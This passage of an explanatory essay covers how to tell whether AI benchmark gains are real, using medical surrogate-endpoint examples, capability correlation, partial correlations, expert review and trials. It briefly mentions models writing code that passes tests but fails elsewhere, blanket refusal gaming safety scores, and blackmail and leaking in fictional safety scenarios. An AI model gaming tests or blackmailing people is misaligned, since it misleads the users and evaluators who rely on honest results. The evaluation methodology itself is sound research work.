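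| The treatment affects only one of several paths | A drug raises the CD4 count, but HIV may also harm patients in other ways | The model writes better patches, but most delays come from unclear requests |
| The treatment works by a path that bypasses the surrogate | Interferon gamma cut serious infections by 70% in children with an immune disorder, with no detectable effect on the surrogates | The model explains its patches better, which saves reviewers time but doesn't raise the score |
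| The treatment has other effects | Fluoride made women's spines 35% denser, but they had more fractures | The model learns to write code that passes the tests and fails elsewhere |

An unchanged benchmark score also doesn't prove that a model hasn't improved. In the interferon case, doctors originally planned a short trial that would have measured only the surrogates, and it would have led them to reject a very effective treatment.

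### Checks that need only more testing

Few people can run a large trial for every new model, so it makes sense to start with cheaper checks.

When a fresh or private copy of the test already exists, the easiest check is to run the model on it. If the gain is much smaller there, leaked answers or lucky selection probably explain the difference, as with the models that did worse on newly written arithmetic problems. But a copy made in the same way has the same design faults, so if the original tests accept bad patches, the new ones probably will too. A private copy also becomes less private each time someone sends its items to a company's servers.

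Next, someone can read the items that the new model solves and the old one didn't, to see whether they require many skills or just one, as with the FrontierMath problems. Exam boards that reuse questions also watch for changes in each question's difficulty, which Jiang and colleagues note can be a sign of a leak. But a reader who wants to find a pattern will usually find one, and reading the items can't show whether the solved problems matter to users.

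Testing a model on a related task that developers haven't optimised for can reveal training that was too narrow. If the benchmark tests Python repairs, the related task could be repairs in a less popular language. The task should differ in format as well as content. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that a shared score format, such as multiple choice or marking by an AI judge, predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did. If both tests use the same kind of AI judge, both scores may rise because the model has learned to produce answers that this kind of judge rates highly.

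Sometimes the most revealing test is one that measures the opposite behavior. A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on a test of refusing harmful requests, so researchers also test whether models refuse harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found that models that did better on one kind of test tended to do worse on the other.

R-Judge, which asks models to label records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, has a similar weakness. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 score of:

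2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this useless program scores 0.69. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that the program beat five of the 21 models they tested, even though those five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

A related task can still mislead in both directions. The developer may have secretly optimised for it too. Or the two tasks may need different abilities, so a real gain on one needn't appear on the other.

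### Removing what general capability explains

If a model gets better at nearly everything, its score on any particular test will probably rise. To learn whether a developer has made special progress on one ability, researchers can work out how much of the rise they would expect from the model's general improvement alone.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to AI safety in *Safetywashing*, their name for presenting improvements in capability as advances in safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to give each model a single capability score, which accounted for 71% of the variation between models.

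Ren and colleagues then ranked the models on each safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer, and calculated how closely each ranking correlated with the ranking by capability. They called any correlation below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
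| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

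Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. A company could raise its score on these by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. On the benchmarks with negative correlations, more capable models did worse, which is unsurprising when a benchmark penalizes knowledge about weapons.

A test result can depend as much on the scoring method as on the ability being tested. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure of calibration is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always claims to be 60% sure. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0.24. Model B is right 95% of the time and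 always claims to be certain. It is overconfident, but its Brier score is better, at 0.05, because it is right more often. In Ren and colleagues' data, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

An obvious objection to Ren and colleagues' method is that its correlations run across models, which is the weaker kind of evidence that Fleming and DeMets warned about. Larger models do better on TruthfulQA, but a new training method might still make a given model more truthful without making it more capable. Researchers could test this by applying the training method to one model and comparing the results before and after. Ren and colleagues reply that the field has tried such norms and that later work tends to ignore them, especially once a benchmark becomes popular. That is a good argument for designing benchmarks that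 are harder to misuse, but it doesn't show that a particular gain on TruthfulQA came from capability.

An improvement can still be valuable when the correlation is high. If more capable models really do repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off. Ren and colleagues accept this, but think safety researchers should work on problems that making models larger won't solve. They add that greater capability can raise other risks, so the total risk may not fall.

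A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, as they also acknowledge, since a benchmark of coin tosses would have one too. Correlation also can't show how many points a model gains as it gets more capable. Their diagram of the method pairs correlation with a "slope", but in a comment on adamk, Ren and colleagues' post *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), nostalgebraist complained that the paper's description of its methods never mentions the term.

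### What later studies found

Later work mostly supports the view that each safety benchmark needs its own check. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to behave dangerously, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and Chatbot Arena ratings. In September 2026, Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were often more closely related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks of the same kind, although the relation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Their findings held for models from both before and after October 2024.

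One of their examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. A model might read that Maria and John often go to the gym and be asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks, yet BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. Desai and colleagues did not remove general capability from their comparisons, and they caution that benchmarks of a broad idea such as bias may disagree because they cover different parts of it.

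Wang and colleagues went a step further and adjusted for capability. The usual tool is the partial correlation. If r is the correlation between two scores, and a and b are their correlations with capability, the correlation that remains is:

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose a safety benchmark and a real safety outcome correlate at 0.7, and each correlates at 0.8 with capability. The partial correlation between them, controlling for capability, is 0.06 / 0.36, or about 0.17, so nearly all of the apparent agreement came from capability.

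Wang and colleagues used ranks and measured capability with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. After they adjusted for capability, AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, still had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks. Some of that correlation is expected, because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. The sample was only 19 models, and the uncertainty range for the correlation was 0.17 to 0.97.

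The adjustment also removes only the capability that researchers measure. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge, not tool use. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an agent can look safe because it uses tools badly. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared across three benchmarks, the small Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score.

Small samples can also mislead. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and one of the R-Judge measures, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation, positive or negative, of at least 0.5 in size.

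### Checks that need people or time

Judging whether a patch is worth having is hard to automate, so the next check is to have experts review a sample of the patches that passed, as maintainers did for METR. To judge a gain, they need to review patches from both the old model and the new one without knowing which is which. Reviewers can spot weak tests, unreadable code and solutions that pass by a trick, but they can't tell how long a developer took to get a usable patch or whether it will cause trouble six months later.

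A randomised trial measures the target directly. Developers' reluctance to work without AI weakened METR's second trial, but a trial that gives one group the old model and the other the new one should have less of this problem. The trial should count everything that matters to users. The cholesterol treatments looked good until researchers counted deaths from other causes, and a coding model could likewise save users time on writing code but lose them more time in later repairs. The people who volunteer for a trial may be unusual, and trials are slow, so the model's developer may have replaced it by the time the results arrive.

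The last check is to write down a prediction about the target beforehand. This takes little effort, but scoring the prediction requires measuring the target. The prediction should state what will change, by how much and by when, and which result would count as a failure. This makes a bad result harder to explain away, though one correct prediction may be luck.

Wang and colleagues' study shows why the details of a prediction matter. Among the first 21 models they tested, more capable models tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. Before testing more models, they predicted that the correlation across all the models would be between −0.20 and 0.25, and that its range of uncertainty would exclude −0.44. The correlation was −0.16, within the predicted range, but its range of uncertainty still included −0.44. If they had written down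 only the first prediction, they could have claimed complete success. They say that nobody independently recorded when they wrote their predictions, so they treat all their analyses as exploratory.

### A coding model gains 20 points

Suppose a new version of a coding model scores 70% on a public benchmark of 500 bug repairs, up from 50% for the old version. Its developer says programmers will get more done. The table gives invented results that would make this claim more or less believable.

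| Check | More confidence | Less confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 500 private items | A gain of 18 points | A gain of 3 points |
| Newly solved items | Many kinds of bug in many projects | Mostly one kind of bug |
| Repairs in another language | A gain of 12 points | No gain |
| General capability | Other abilities improved too | Only this benchmark improved |
| Expert review of 200 passes from each version | Engineers accept half of each | Acceptance falls from 50% to 36% |
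| Randomised trial | Work takes 10% less time, with no more faults | No time saved, or more faults |
| Written prediction | The trial saves more than the 5% predicted | The trial saves far less than predicted |

With 500 private items, the measured gain has a margin of error of about six points. A private gain of 18 points is therefore consistent with the full 20-point public gain, while a private gain of three would mean most of the public gain doesn't carry over to new problems.

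The check on general capability helps to test a claim that a model has made a special advance in programming. Suppose earlier models whose general capability rose by the same amount gained 12 points on this benchmark. Those 12 points still count as a benefit to users, who are glad to have a model that is better at everything. But if the developer claims a special advance in programming, only the other eight points are evidence for it. Those eight could also come from training on very similar problems, which the private items and the repairs in another language would help to reveal.

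Expert review can show that a higher pass rate has produced no more usable repairs. The old version passes on 50 of every 100 bugs, and engineers accept half of those patches, leaving 25 usable repairs. If they accept half of the new version's 70 passing patches, there are 35 usable repairs. If they accept only 36%, there are still about 25, and users have about 20 more patches to reject.

The trial deserves the most weight. But an estimated saving of 1% of developers' time, with a range from 6% slower to 8% faster, is disappointing without establishing that the model is useless, because a saving of 5% would be valuable and is well within the range. If the private items showed a gain of 18 points and the trial found almost no saving, the model is most likely better at repairs and something else is holding the developers up. If the private gain was tiny but the trial found a clear saving,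 users should believe the trial, because the new version may be better in a way that the benchmark doesn't measure, as interferon was.

A company with 20 programmers can't run a trial large enough to detect a saving of 5%. But it can collect 50 of its own recent bugs, which are private and close to its target. It can then run both versions on them and have its engineers review the patches without knowing which version wrote each one. Before starting, the company should write down how many more usable patches would justify switching.
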